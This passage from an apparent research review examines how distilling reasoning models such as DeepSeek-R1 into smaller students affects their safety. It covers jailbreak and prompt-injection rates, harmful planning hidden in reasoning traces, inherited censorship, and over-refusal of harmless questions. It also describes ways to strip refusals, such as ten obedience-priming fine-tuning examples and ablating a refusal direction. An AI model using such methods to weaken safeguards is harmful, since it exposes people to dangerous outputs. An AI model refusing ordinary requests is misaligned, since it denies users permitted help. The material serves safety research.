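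On jailbreaks, the student was very close to R1, against which attacks succeeded 73.9% of the time. It was also close to R1 on prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions meant to override the model's real task. Those attacks succeeded 25.1% of the time against Llama, 39.0% against the student and 40.2% against R1. Both results look more like copying than erosion, and on jailbreaks the copied behavior was useful. A single distillation may therefore produce both copying and erosion, which an average over many benchmarks would hide.

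On 250 harmless XSTest prompts, Llama fully or partly refused 3.2% and the student 5.2%. The difference is only five prompts, but it gives no sign that the student had become more permissive in general. Some of the student's refusals made little sense. For example, when asked about Harry Potter's criminal history, it replied that it had no access to internal company information.

Zhou and colleagues also asked how much the unsafe answers would help someone with bad intentions. They used two reward models, which are trained to rate qualities such as helpfulness, to score answers to the AirBench prompts that both Llama and the student had answered unsafely. Both reward models scored the student's answers higher than Llama's. In the phishing conversations, the student's average rating for persuasion, rapport and argument was 1.96 out of 5, compared with 1.61 for Llama and 2.89 for R1.

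As in the ChatGPT imitation studies, these ratings may partly reflect style, because the student's answers were more detailed and better organized. Llama 3.3 also graded the phishing conversations, including its own. The result is still plausible, since distillation is meant to make the student more capable. It means the ASR can understate the change in risk, because a vague harmful answer counts the same as a detailed, usable one.

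### Unsafe traces behind safe answers

A reasoning model can refuse in its final answer after writing harmful material in its trace. Zhou and colleagues scored the trace and the answer separately for the student and R1. The table again shows the percentage that were safe.

| | Student: answer | Student: trace | R1: answer | R1: trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirBench | 46.0 | 40.4 | 51.6 | 48.5 |
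| MITRE | 22.3 | 20.2 | 7.4 | 4.8 |
| Code interpreter | 43.2 | 35.0 | 49.6 | 38.9 |
| WildGuard | 28.7 | 15.3 | 33.2 | 18.9 |

(The WildGuard answer scores imply a slightly different ASR from the one the same paper gives in its jailbreak results. The gap between answers and traces is much larger than that discrepancy.)

In these models, the trace usually determines whether a refusal follows. The model normally refuses if it considers in its trace whether the request is safe and decides that it isn't, and normally complies if it never raises the question. But it may raise the question only after considering how to carry out the request. In one example, a user asks how to break into the United Nations' computer networks. In its trace, the model considers phishing emails and then compromising an outside supplier, and only afterwards notes that this is illegal. Its final answer is a one-line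 refusal.

Other mismatches are milder. When a user asked how to reword academic articles to get past plagiarism checkers, the model recognized the problem early in its trace and worked out some advice on honest paraphrasing. The judge marked the trace as less safe than the answer, but the trace contained little that would help someone cheat.

DeepSeek's own tests of R1 also found a much lower safety score when the trace was included, but on only one of six benchmarks. On that benchmark, HarmBench, R1 without the company's external filter scored 58.0 with its trace hidden and 35.0 with the trace included (higher is safer). On the other five, hiding the trace changed the score by about a point or less in either direction. Many of the HarmBench failures involved copyright, such as writing out song lyrics, so much of the gap may have little to do with dangerous instructions.

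Anyone who runs an open-weight student can read its reasoning trace, so a test should score the trace as well as the final answer. Checking the trace also matters when building a training set from a reasoning model's outputs. A filter that checks only final answers would accept the United Nations example as a good refusal, and the next student would learn to plan the attack before declining to help with it.

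### Tests of the other students

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, tested all six students with CHiSafetyBench, a Chinese-language benchmark. In one part, the model identifies risky content in multiple-choice questions. The other part measures how often the model refuses risky questions and how often it answers harmfully. The researchers described their results as before and after distillation, using an instruct model as the "before" for each student. According to DeepSeek, however, only the 70B student started from the instruct model it was compared with. In the other five rows below, the first figure in each cell is for a related instruct model, not the student's starting model.

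| Student | Risk identification (%) | Refusals (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 51.5 → 54.4 | 59.0 → 59.0 | 15.8 → 7.1 |
| Qwen-7B | 70.0 → 66.5 | 64.2 → 60.5 | 7.1 → 3.0 |
| Llama-8B | 69.2 → 76.5 | 60.7 → 59.4 | 3.7 → 3.0 |
| Qwen-14B | 91.6 → 81.9 | 63.9 → 59.4 | 0.0 → 1.3 |
| Qwen-32B | 87.7 → 82.1 | 63.7 → 62.9 | 0.0 → 0.9 |
| Llama-70B | 87.4 → 82.6 | 52.5 → 55.1 | 6.9 → 3.5 |

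The 70B student got worse at identifying risky content, but it refused slightly more often and gave half as many harmful answers. This is almost the reverse of how the same model changed on the English tests. The numbers are small, since the percentages fit a set of 463 questions, which would mean 32 harmful answers before distillation and 16 after. Language may still explain part of the difference. DeepSeek's general examples were mostly in Chinese and English, and Llama had seen less Chinese than Qwen had. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Chinese examples in the distillation data helped the 8B student in this way. Their results for responsible guidance on the risky questions fit that explanation, because both Llama students gave it more often after distillation and all four Qwen students gave it less often.

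The results were mixed except on discrimination, where all six students were worse than their comparison models at identifying discriminatory content and refused discriminatory questions less often. For the 70B pair, accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell from 76.5% to 62.2%. A developer who looked only at the overall rate of harmful answers would have missed these declines.

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of behavior. It compares instruct models with reasoning models made in several ways, including four R1 students (the 1.5B, 7B and 14B Qwen models and the 8B Llama). The table shows some of the R1 students' average results.

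| | Instruct models (%) | R1 students (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to harmful requests | 80 | 20 |
| Toxicity score, neutral instructions | 17.7 | 20.3 |
| Stereotyped answers, neutral instructions | 4.9 | 10.5 |
| Refuses to give a simple moral verdict | 0.5 | 32.0 |
| Reveals private data after three examples of declining | 22.4 | 5.1 |
| Declines questions about events after its training | 24.5 | 8.2 |

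The students were better than the instruct models at keeping personal data private, but they still revealed it 81.5% of the time when given no examples. They were about as toxic as the instruct models but stereotyped people more, and they often refused to judge whether an ordinary action was wrong. The largest change was on harmful requests, where the share of safe responses fell from 80% to 20%.

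All four of these students started from raw models, so the drop from 80 to 20 shows that R1's data gave them far weaker refusals than the instruct models had. This is evidence that safety behavior failed to transfer, not that distillation removed three-quarters of the students' refusals. Neither this study nor the Chinese one measured the safety of the raw models, so it is unclear whether the students gained a few refusals or none. Kini and colleagues scored only the final answers, so their figures leave out any harmful material in the traces.

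The same problem affects their measure of drift, the KL divergence of the reasoning model from an instruct model on test prompts. For the 1.5B student, they used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the reference, but DeepSeek had started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Those two models already differed in their mathematics and instruction training, so some of the measured drift existed before DeepSeek trained the student on R1's data.

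Kini and colleagues recommend that developers report drift as a warning sign, but their own results suggest treating it cautiously. On neutral toxicity prompts, drift was 357 for the 1.5B student and 346 for a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning. Yet average toxicity rose by less than 3 points among the R1 students and by nearly 14 among the models trained with reinforcement learning. Those averages cover models of several sizes, so the comparison is loose, but a large drift doesn't have to mean a large loss of safety.

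Bias got worse relative to the instruct models in both the Chinese tests and the 2026 study. Zhou and colleagues found an improvement on hate and toxicity in English. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because a model can produce fewer slurs while agreeing with more stereotypes. The studies differ most on plainly harmful requests. The English before-and-after test found a moderate loss, the Chinese version found a small gain, and the comparison of students that started from raw models with their instruct siblings found a huge gap. These three results don't fit a general claim that reasoning distillation destroys safety, or that it is harmless.

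### Did the students inherit R1's censorship?

R1 avoids many political questions that are sensitive in China. Most Western models answer these questions, so R1 is a useful test case: a student based on Llama would be unlikely to have the habit already. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected questions on such topics from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They removed any that o3-mini, GPT-4o or a Llama model treated as unsafe, and kept 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored. R1 skipped its reasoning for all of them, producing a stock statement favorable to the Chinese government in about 97% of cases and refusing in the rest.

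The students censored almost none of the 10,030 prompts, from 0.15% (about 15 prompts) for the 70B Llama student to 0.30% (about 30) for the 32B Qwen student. V3, the chat model that supplied some of the training data, censored 13.4%. Most of the prompts the students did censor concerned the Tiananmen Square massacre, and the censorship usually took a different form from R1's. In one case, the student introduced itself as DeepSeek-R1 in its reasoning trace and then refused to answer.

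Naseh and colleagues think a few censored examples may have got into the distillation data but leave the question open. DeepSeek trained R1 and its students on the same 800,000 examples, and only R1 ended up censoring its answers. The examples therefore probably contained little censorship, and R1 probably acquired most of its censorship from V3-Base or the second round of reinforcement learning, neither of which the students shared.

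The test counted only refusals and stock statements, so a student that reasoned at length and then gave a slanted or incomplete account of Tiananmen would have passed. It also used only English prompts. R1 censored 99.6% of the same prompts in Chinese but 61.2% in Farsi, so the students may behave differently in Chinese than in English.

A second experiment showed that censorship can transfer easily when the training data do contain it. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning examples plus a small number of censored answers about Taiwan, then tested it on 200 other questions about Taiwan.

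| Censored examples added | Taiwan questions censored |
|---|---|
| 10, chosen at random | 82.0% |
| 10, chosen to cover different subtopics | 84.5% |
| 10, all with the same refusal sentence | 98.5% |
| 30, chosen at random | 95.5% |

The censored examples had little effect on the benchmarks a developer would normally check. The score on graduate-level science questions was 41.9% with no examples and 43.4% with 30. The score on a mathematics test fell from 84.6% to 81.2% with 30 examples, but it fell just as far with one, so the number of examples doesn't seem to explain the drop. The student also began to censor other Chinese political topics and sometimes answered ordinary science questions without reasoning first.

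The experiment shows that thirty examples can be enough to pass on a habit. Those thirty were about 3% of its training set, and the same share of DeepSeek's data would be more than 23,000 examples. Because the experiment doesn't show whether the number or the share matters more, it can't be used to estimate how many censored answers DeepSeek's set contained.

Developers distilling from R1 can find its censored answers fairly easily because they come with an empty reasoning trace. A developer can pull out every example that has no reasoning and read those that touch on politics. Some of the examples without reasoning won't be censored answers, because DeepSeek deliberately left out the reasoning for simple messages such as "hello".

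### The comparisons a sound test needs

To find out what a distillation did, a developer needs to test at least four models on the same prompts with the same judge: the starting model, the teacher, the student and a control. The control is a second copy of the starting model, trained in the same way on similar data from another source. For the 70B student, the control could be Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct trained on the student's training prompts with answers from a different reasoning model, keeping the answers' length and format and the number of training passes as close as possible.

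The control matters because training itself can make a student model lose refusals, no matter who wrote the answers it trains on. The table gives invented attack success rates (ASRs) for three distillations.

| | Copied flaw | Erosion | Partial transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10% | 10% | 65% |
| Teacher | 30% | 5% | 5% |
| Student | 28% | 28% | 40% |
| Control | 12% | 27% | 63% |

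In the first two distillations, the student goes from 10% to 28%. In the first, the control barely changes, so the harm came from this teacher's answers, and a safer teacher should help. In the second, the teacher is very safe, and the control gets worse by almost as much as the student. Changing the teacher would probably help little there, so the developer should change the data or the training method. In the third, the student starts as a raw model. It has learned some of its teacher's refusals, which the control did not, but it still lacks many of them.

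None of the before-and-after studies of R1's students included a control of this kind. The Taiwan experiment came closest. It compared a copy of the model trained on the reasoning examples alone with copies trained on the same examples plus censored answers. The censorship can therefore be attributed to those answers with some confidence, while the cause of the 70B student's losses remains uncertain. A developer who can't afford to train a large student twice could run the control on a smaller model from the same family, although the Chinese results suggest that effects can vary with size.

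Tests of the teacher should also use the checkpoint that wrote the data, without any filter added in the company's product. DeepSeek's service checks conversations against a list of keywords and sends suspicious ones to V3 for review. In DeepSeek's jailbreak tests, 85.9% of R1's responses were unsafe without this system and 4.3% with it. A developer who tested only the filtered service would greatly overestimate the safety of the model that wrote the data. Distillation doesn't give the student this filter, as with Alpaca's demo.

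The sampling settings should suit each model. DeepSeek advises running its R1 models at a temperature (how random the choice of each token is) of 0.5 to 0.7, and found that always choosing the most likely token made long answers more repetitive. At these temperatures, the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next, so the tester should sample several answers per prompt and report how much the results vary. With a test the size of the MITRE set, that variation could be as large as the drop the test is meant to measure.

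## Choosing the teacher and the refusal examples

When distillation data contain few refusals, one possible fix is to train the student on refusals from a teacher that refuses well. Researchers have tried this on about a dozen students. Some became much safer, but others became less safe than their starting models, and choosing a safer teacher didn't reliably prevent this.

### Copying o1-mini's refusals

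*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the simplest approach, training students on the teacher's unedited answers. The researchers, a different team from the one that ran the Chinese tests, collected answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to 28,190 harmful or sensitive prompts in ten languages. They used these answers to train three assistants that already refused most harmful requests. They trained with LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them, in this case about 0.5% of the parameters.

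They tested the students on MultiJail, which has 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages, six of which were absent from the training data. GPT-4o labeled each response safe, unsafe or invalid (incoherent or irrelevant). On this test, o1-mini had an attack success rate (ASR) of 3.1%. The table also gives scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

| | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-8B |
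|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, starting model (%) | 12.5 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| ASR, trained on all of o1-mini's answers (%) | 13.9 | 21.6 | 8.3 |
| ASR, trained on its simple refusals only (%) | 5.9 | 12.0 | 4.0 |
| Mathematics, starting model (%) | 70.4 | 60.6 | 92.1 |
| Mathematics, trained on all answers (%) | 62.6 | 53.0 | 87.5 |
| Mathematics, trained on simple refusals only (%) | 61.5 | 55.3 | 87.7 |

Training on all the answers made Gemma and Qwen less safe every time. Over five runs, Gemma's ASR ranged from 18.8% to 21.6% and Qwen's from 8.2% to 8.9%. Llama's increase was not statistically significant, and in three of its four runs the ASR fell slightly below 12.5%. But the share of safe responses also fell in those three runs, from 77% to about 71%, because Llama gave more invalid ones, and the ASR alone does not show this drop.

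Invalid responses can also make a starting model look safer than it is. Before training, 87% of Qwen's Swahili responses were invalid. After training, that share was about 10 points lower and the share of unsafe responses was higher by a similar amount, so some of Qwen's apparent loss of safety came from getting better at answering in Swahili.

The problem also appeared in larger students and without LoRA. The ASR rose from 3.2% to 11.6% for Llama-2-13B-chat, from 4.8% to 11.6% for Gemma-3-12B, and from 6.9% to 7.7% for Qwen3-14B. When the researchers trained all of Gemma-2-2B's weights instead of using LoRA, its ASR still reached 19.8%.

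These results look very different from the 2023 GPT4-Alpaca result, in which a better teacher made a raw LLaMA far less toxic. The raw LLaMA had almost no refusals to lose, whereas Gemma-2-2B already had an ASR within two points of o1-mini's. Copying the teacher perfectly would have improved Gemma only slightly, while damage from training could make it much worse.

### Boundary refusals and two other explanations

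Zhang and colleagues propose three causes: the kind of answers o1-mini gave, amplification of its flaws, and forgetting. They ran an experiment on only the first.

Many of o1-mini's answers were boundary refusals. When asked whether Hitler had some good ideas, it discussed motorways and employment, then explained why the regime's crimes outweighed any such policies. The distilled Gemma had learned to discuss the subject in a balanced tone, but it listed ideas that had appealed to Germans at the time, including antisemitism, without the teacher's clear conclusion.

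The researchers used another model, Gemma-3-12B, to sort the training answers. It labeled 57.2% simple refusals, 33.1% boundary refusals and 9.7% neither. These are rough estimates, partly because the definition of a boundary refusal covered not only close discussion of a dangerous subject but also features such as bullet points and mathematics questions, which earlier research had linked to a loss of safety.

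When they retrained the students on simple refusals only, Llama and Qwen became safer than their starting models. Gemma still became less safe, but its ASR rose by 7 points instead of nearly 17. This is good evidence that the choice of examples matters, though it doesn't show that boundary refusals alone made the students less safe. Keeping only simple refusals also removed the "neither" answers, which included any harmful answers o1-mini had given, and cut the dataset by 43%. The researchers didn't compare this with removing the same number of examples at random.

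The mathematics scores show that the retrained students still answered ordinary questions. But the researchers didn't test them on harmless requests that sound dangerous, so some of the gain in safety may have come from refusing too much. Bianchi and colleagues saw overcaution with just 2,000 safety examples among 20,000 ordinary ones, and these students trained only on refusals, about 16,000 of them.

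The second proposed cause is that distillation amplifies a teacher's flaws. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) gives this some support, reporting that students pick up a teacher's errors disproportionately, and more so when training relies more heavily on the teacher. But o1-mini answered only about 98 of the 3,150 test prompts unsafely, compared with about 680 for the distilled Gemma, so Gemma failed mostly on prompts that its teacher had handled safely. In one example, o1-mini refused a question in Korean about sending anthrax by post, while the distilled Llama gave safety advice for the sender. To test for amplification, the researchers would have needed a second teacher with different flaws.

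The third is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow task overwrites what a network learned earlier. The students' mathematics scores fell by about 5 to 8 points, so they probably forgot something. But scores fell about as much for the students trained on simple refusals, and two of those students became safer. The drop in mathematics is therefore weak evidence about why the refusals failed. A control trained on unrelated answers of similar length would test the forgetting explanation more directly.

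### Seven teachers and six students

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) compares teachers directly. It uses deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method in which the student learns to reason about safety rules before it answers. The teacher receives a prompt, the written policy for that type of request, and an instruction to check its answer against the policy. It then writes a reasoning trace and an answer. Before training, Pathmanathan and Huang remove poor examples with Llama Guard and delete the policy from the prompts, so the student has to learn to apply the rules without seeing them.

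Six of the teachers were DeepSeek's distilled R1 models, and the seventh was QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. The students were small instruct models. The table gives the ASR on WildJailbreak for the five students whose starting models the researchers also tested, followed by their average.

| Teacher | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | Llama 1B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
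| None (starting model) | 48.1 | 51.1 | 18.7 | 24.8 | 35.4 | 35.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 14.4 | 26.4 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 22.2 | 20.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 16.4 | 21.9 | 21.4 | 22.4 | 17.8 | 20.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 11.6 | 26.5 | 11.0 | 25.0 | 9.8 | 16.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14.0 | 20.8 | 44.1 | 25.1 | 15.4 | 23.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 15.4 | 24.0 | 25.6 | 35.5 | 21.0 | 24.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 13.7 | 18.8 | 47.3 | 28.6 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
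| QwQ-32B | 37.6 | 67.3 | 20.4 | 35.5 | 54.2 | 43.0 |

Every R1 teacher made the students safer on average. The larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to the training prompts, but their students were no safer than those of the smaller teachers. The 8B Llama teacher produced the safest students on average. The 70B teacher made Llama 1B much less safe on one benchmark and also raised its attack success rate on the other two. QwQ made the 1.5B and 14B Qwen students less safe on all three benchmarks.

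The filter may partly explain why the safer teachers had no clear advantage. If Llama Guard removes a teacher's harmful answers before training, those answers can't directly harm the student. Teachers still differ in how well they reason, how they write and how easily a given student can imitate them. A shared starting point didn't guarantee a good match either. The 14B Qwen student did better with the 8B Llama teacher than with R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, although the latter came from the raw version of the same Qwen model.

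Llama 1B and Qwen 7B, the two students whose starting models were safest on this test, gained the least. Only one of the seven teachers made Llama 1B safer on WildJailbreak. This could be chance with so few models, but the pattern fits the o1-mini results, where the starting models were already fairly safe.

The measured change in safety also depends on the test. After being taught by the 70B model, Qwen 7B did slightly worse on WildJailbreak. But attacks in which another language model repeatedly rewrote requests to get past the student's refusals succeeded 18% of the time, down from 68%. Llama Guard both filtered the training data and judged the answers on the three benchmarks, so students may also have learned to write harmful answers that this classifier misses.

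The strongest reason to use a large teacher was that the student kept more of its ability. The 14B student scored 44.2% on GSM8K with the 1.5B teacher, 68.4% with the 7B teacher and 87.1% with the 32B teacher. Pathmanathan and Huang put the 14B student's overall loss of ability with the smallest teacher at 48–57%. The 0.5B student had less ability to lose, and scored 12.3% with the smallest teacher and 13.7% with the 32B one.

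A large teacher didn't guarantee a capable student, though. With QwQ as its teacher, the 1.5B student scored just 5.7% on GSM8K. The tests cut responses off at 2,048 tokens, so students that imitated very long traces may have run out of space before they answered. That could explain some of the mathematics failures, but it doesn't obviously explain these students' many harmful answers.

Some evidence does favor stronger teachers. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) compared three sources of safety training data for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B: DeepSeek-V3.2, the 235B Qwen3 reasoning model and the student itself. Self-distillation helped only slightly, and both large teachers produced a lower ASR than it did on all four safety benchmarks. These teachers were far more capable than most of those in the table above, and their advantage seems to have come from analyzing the harmful requests better.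 A very capable teacher can therefore help, but size is a poor guide for choosing among ordinary candidates.

A teacher's flaw can also pass directly to its students. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) studies small agents that break a policy after seeing earlier, correct decisions. The researchers trained separate students on conversations from a sound teacher and from one with this flaw, keeping only the actions so that the training data differed in nothing else. The sound teacher's students followed the policy throughout, while the flawed teacher's students violated it. This comparison isolates the effect of the teacher's decisions better than the others do, because differences in writing style and reasoning can't explain the result.

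### Flaws that come back from the starting model

Students often gave both safe and harmful answers to the same request. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt. For many prompts that a student had failed on its first try, more than half of its responses were safe.

In one example, a user asks how a mad scientist in a novel might make a virus deadlier. Before distillation, the Qwen 1.5B student gives a long, detailed answer. After distillation, it declines in one sampled response because discussing how to modify viruses could cause harm. In another response to the same request, it considers its policy on harassment and hate, finds no hate in the request, and decides that it can comply. The student has learned to reason about safety policies, but in the second response it applies the wrong one.

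The researchers suspected that the harmful responses came from habits the student had before distillation, and they used two measures to compare it with its starting model. The first is the average KL divergence between the two models' predictions. Let $p$ be the distilled student, $p_0$ its starting model, and $L$ the number of tokens in the prompt and response together. Then

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid c_l)\parallel p_0(\cdot \mid c_l)\big),$$

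where $c_l$ is the text before token $l$. A low value means that, for this text, distillation barely changed the model's predictions. Harmful responses tended to have lower values than safe ones. But the two groups overlapped considerably, probably because most tokens in a response have little to do with whether it is harmful.

The second measure, latent similarity, compares the models' internal states. At each layer, a language model represents a token as a long list of numbers, or vector. The researchers ran both models on the same prompt and response, took the vectors for the final token at the same layer, $h$ and $h_0$, and calculated the cosine of the angle between them:

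$$\frac{h \cdot h_0}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert h_0\rVert}.$$

A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. For example, $(3,4)$ and $(4,3)$ have a cosine of 0.96, while $(3,4)$ and $(4,-3)$ have a cosine of 0. Harmful responses had higher similarity than safe ones, and cosine similarity separated the two groups more clearly than KL did.

Pathmanathan and Huang then used this to choose among a student's eight responses, keeping the one with the lowest similarity to the starting model. They used layer 12 throughout, and the ASR fell by an average of 28% to 35%, depending on the benchmark. On WildJailbreak the cut was 31%, which would take a student from 20% to about 14%. Choosing at random made almost no difference. The method lowered scores by about 8% on GSM8K and 11% on general knowledge, in relative terms, and it requires extra computing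 to write eight responses and run a second model.

These results are consistent with flaws returning from the starting model, but they don't prove it. Because distillation taught the students to refuse, a refusal will look unlike the starting model's behavior and a compliant answer will look more like it. The measures may therefore detect refusals without showing where a harmful answer came from. A more direct test would check whether the student's remaining failures occur on the same prompts as the starting model's and have similar content.

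For comparison, the researchers applied the same selection method to ordinary instruct models, using their raw versions as the starting models, and the attack success rate changed by no more than about 2%. If the method worked simply by favoring refusals, it should have helped these models too. The result makes the starting-model explanation more plausible, at least for students trained on reasoning traces.

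Reinforcement learning after distillation didn't reliably remove the problem. For Llama 1B with the 8B Llama teacher, it raised the ASR on WildJailbreak from 11.0%, the student's best result, to 34.1%.

### What Microsoft and Google report

Companies that distill from their own models or a partner's can freely choose the teacher, the prompts and the starting model. Some report which safety data they use, but the companies publish few safety results.

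*Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a 14B model that Microsoft, a close partner of OpenAI, trained on 1.4 million prompts with reasoning traces and answers from OpenAI's o3-mini. The prompts covered mathematics, science, programming and safety. For the safety prompts, Microsoft gave o3-mini detailed guidelines, then removed them before training the student, much as in deliberative alignment. The student still tended to repeat versions of the guidelines in its traces, so Microsoft also trained it not to reveal them in its final answers.

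Microsoft tried starting from the finished Phi-4 assistant and from an earlier checkpoint without the usual assistant training. Both led to similar reasoning scores, but the student that started from the finished assistant was slightly safer, so Microsoft used that one. This suggests that a developer may be able to start from a safety-trained assistant without giving up reasoning ability.

Even with these precautions, the student showed a "minor regression" in safety compared with Phi-4. In the tests, one language model played the user and another judged the conversation for successful jailbreaks, harmful content and leaks of intellectual property. The report gives no figures for these tests, so readers can't tell how large the regression was. It does give figures for recognizing toxic statements, where accuracy rose from 72.6% for Phi-4 to 86.7% for the student, while accuracy on neutral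 statements fell from 90.0% to 84.7%. The student was more likely to label a statement toxic, including when it wasn't. But this test measures classification, so it is weak evidence of how often the student refuses harmless requests.

*Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (2026) describes a later Microsoft model whose training included public safety datasets and internal examples of requests it should refuse. In automated tests, the model violated safety policies in 1.4% of cases with text prompts and 4.5% with images. The report doesn't give the same figures for the starting model, so we can't tell whether this training helped.

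Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) is even less specific. Google filtered unsafe outputs from its post-training data, along with examples in which a model misidentified itself, a problem that affected many ChatGPT imitators. It tested the models without external safety filters and reported "minimal policy violations" and few unjustified refusals, but gave no rates. The report doesn't name a teacher, so readers can't tell how much of this behavior came from distillation.

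### Picking a teacher and its examples

A developer should first test each candidate teacher on the prompts that will go into the training set, including the safety policy if the teacher will see it when writing the data. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, for example, allowed the teacher to break the policy on at most 19 of 384 restricted items, or about 5%. Filtering can remove obvious failures, but a filter that checks only for harmful text may miss a consistent error in how the teacher applies a policy.

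The best teacher also depends on the student. R1-Distill-Llama-70B was a reasonable choice for Qwen 1.5B and a terrible one for Llama 1B, so it's worth training the intended student briefly on data from two or three promising teachers before generating the full set. A large teacher is most worth using when the student is big enough to use its skills. A small teacher costs less and may be enough for a very small student. Shang and colleagues even got good safety results from a 1.7B teacher whose pretraining had emphasized safety.

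Simple refusals are the safer default for clearly harmful requests. They are easy to check, and they worked better than the full set of o1-mini's answers in all three students. But a student trained only on simple refusals may not learn to discuss medicine, war or extremism with people who have good reasons to ask, so a developer also needs some nuanced answers on those subjects.

One way to get both is to label the prompt and the answer separately. A careful discussion of Hitler's policies is a suitable answer to a history question, but an equally careful discussion of how to send anthrax is unsuitable even with warnings. The developer can then keep nuanced answers to legitimate questions and replace answers to harmful requests with simple refusals. Nobody has tested this approach in the o1-mini experiment, so a developer who tries it should compare it with simple refusals alone on ASR and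 over-refusal.

If the starting model is already about as safe as the teacher, training it on a large set of the teacher's refusals does little to improve its safety. The developer should try a small set first, and keep it only if the student handles harmful requests better than the starting model without refusing more harmless ones.

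## Choosing the training data and format: why harmless examples weaken refusals

Most distillation data consist of ordinary questions with useful answers and contain few refusals. Training on these harmless examples can still make an assistant comply with harmful requests it used to refuse. This may explain some of the safety losses in the 70B Llama model distilled from R1.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the effect in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned each model for one pass through an ordinary instruction dataset, then gave it 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table shows the share of answers that scored 5 before and after fine-tuning.

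| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

(The starting figures differ between rows because each dataset has its own system prompt.)

Training on either Alpaca or Dolly weakened refusals. Training on Alpaca is response-based distillation, but Databricks employees wrote Dolly's answers by hand, so refusals can weaken even without a teacher model.

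Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally led to more harmful answers, but extra passes through the data didn't necessarily do so. Safety training seemed consistently more vulnerable on malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than on the other categories.

Qi and colleagues did far more damage with a much smaller dataset. They wrote ten examples, none of them toxic, that taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to put obedience first and to open its answers by agreeing. After ten passes through these examples, the model's answers to 87.3% of the harmful instructions received the highest harmfulness score.

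### Refusals that depend on the first few words

That result fits an explanation from some of the same researchers. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that ordinary safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Lin and colleagues' token comparison suggested that even a raw model can mostly finish a refusal once it has begun one. But if an answer begins "Sure, here are the steps", the model is likely to go on to give them, and safety training may have done little to change that.

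Suppose a model opens with a refusal on 98% of harmful requests and with compliance on 2%. It goes on to give a harmful answer in 95% of the cases where it opened with compliance and 1% of those where it opened with a refusal. With these invented figures, its attack success rate (ASR) is

$$0.02 \times 0.95 + 0.98 \times 0.01 \approx 3\%.$$

Now suppose that training on harmless answers raises the share of compliant openings to 40% and changes nothing else. The ASR becomes

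$$0.40 \times 0.95 + 0.60 \times 0.01 \approx 39\%.$$

A model that caught itself in half of the cases where it had begun to comply would have an ASR of about 21% instead.

Harmless data can plausibly cause such a shift because nearly every response in it starts answering immediately. Training makes these openings more likely, and no example trains the model to keep its old opening for harmful prompts. The 2024 paper therefore proposes a fine-tuning loss that limits how much the model's probabilities can change for the first few tokens of a response.

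Developers can also make the original safety training reach further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of an unsafe answer. Between tokens 20 and 100, mean suppression across three models was 3.3 after standard preference optimization and 9.0 after a version that introduced the training in stages. The staged models also held up better when an attacker wrote the first words of their answer. This makes it plausible that they would keep more of their refusals through later fine-tuning, but the attack doesn't test that.

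### The refusal direction

Other researchers have looked for refusal in the vectors with which a model represents each token at each layer. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) averaged these vectors over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

The result is called the refusal direction. Real models use thousands of numbers per vector, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the harmful average is $(4,5)$ and the harmless average is $(1,1)$, then $r = (3,4)$. Dividing by its length, 5, gives the unit vector $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$. A new prompt with vector $h = (5,5)$ has a component of $h \cdot \hat{r} = 7$ along this direction. To remove that component, the researchers calculate

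$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r} = (5,5) - 7\,(0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6),$$

which is at right angles to $r$. The rest of the vector stays as it was.

The researchers removed the direction $r$ from the activations at every layer and token while chat models answered 100 harmful instructions. Models that had refused nearly all of them largely stopped refusing. Adding $r$ instead made the models refuse harmless instructions. If refusal depends this heavily on one direction, then training that turns or shrinks it could weaken refusals on many subjects at once, even if the training data mention none of them.

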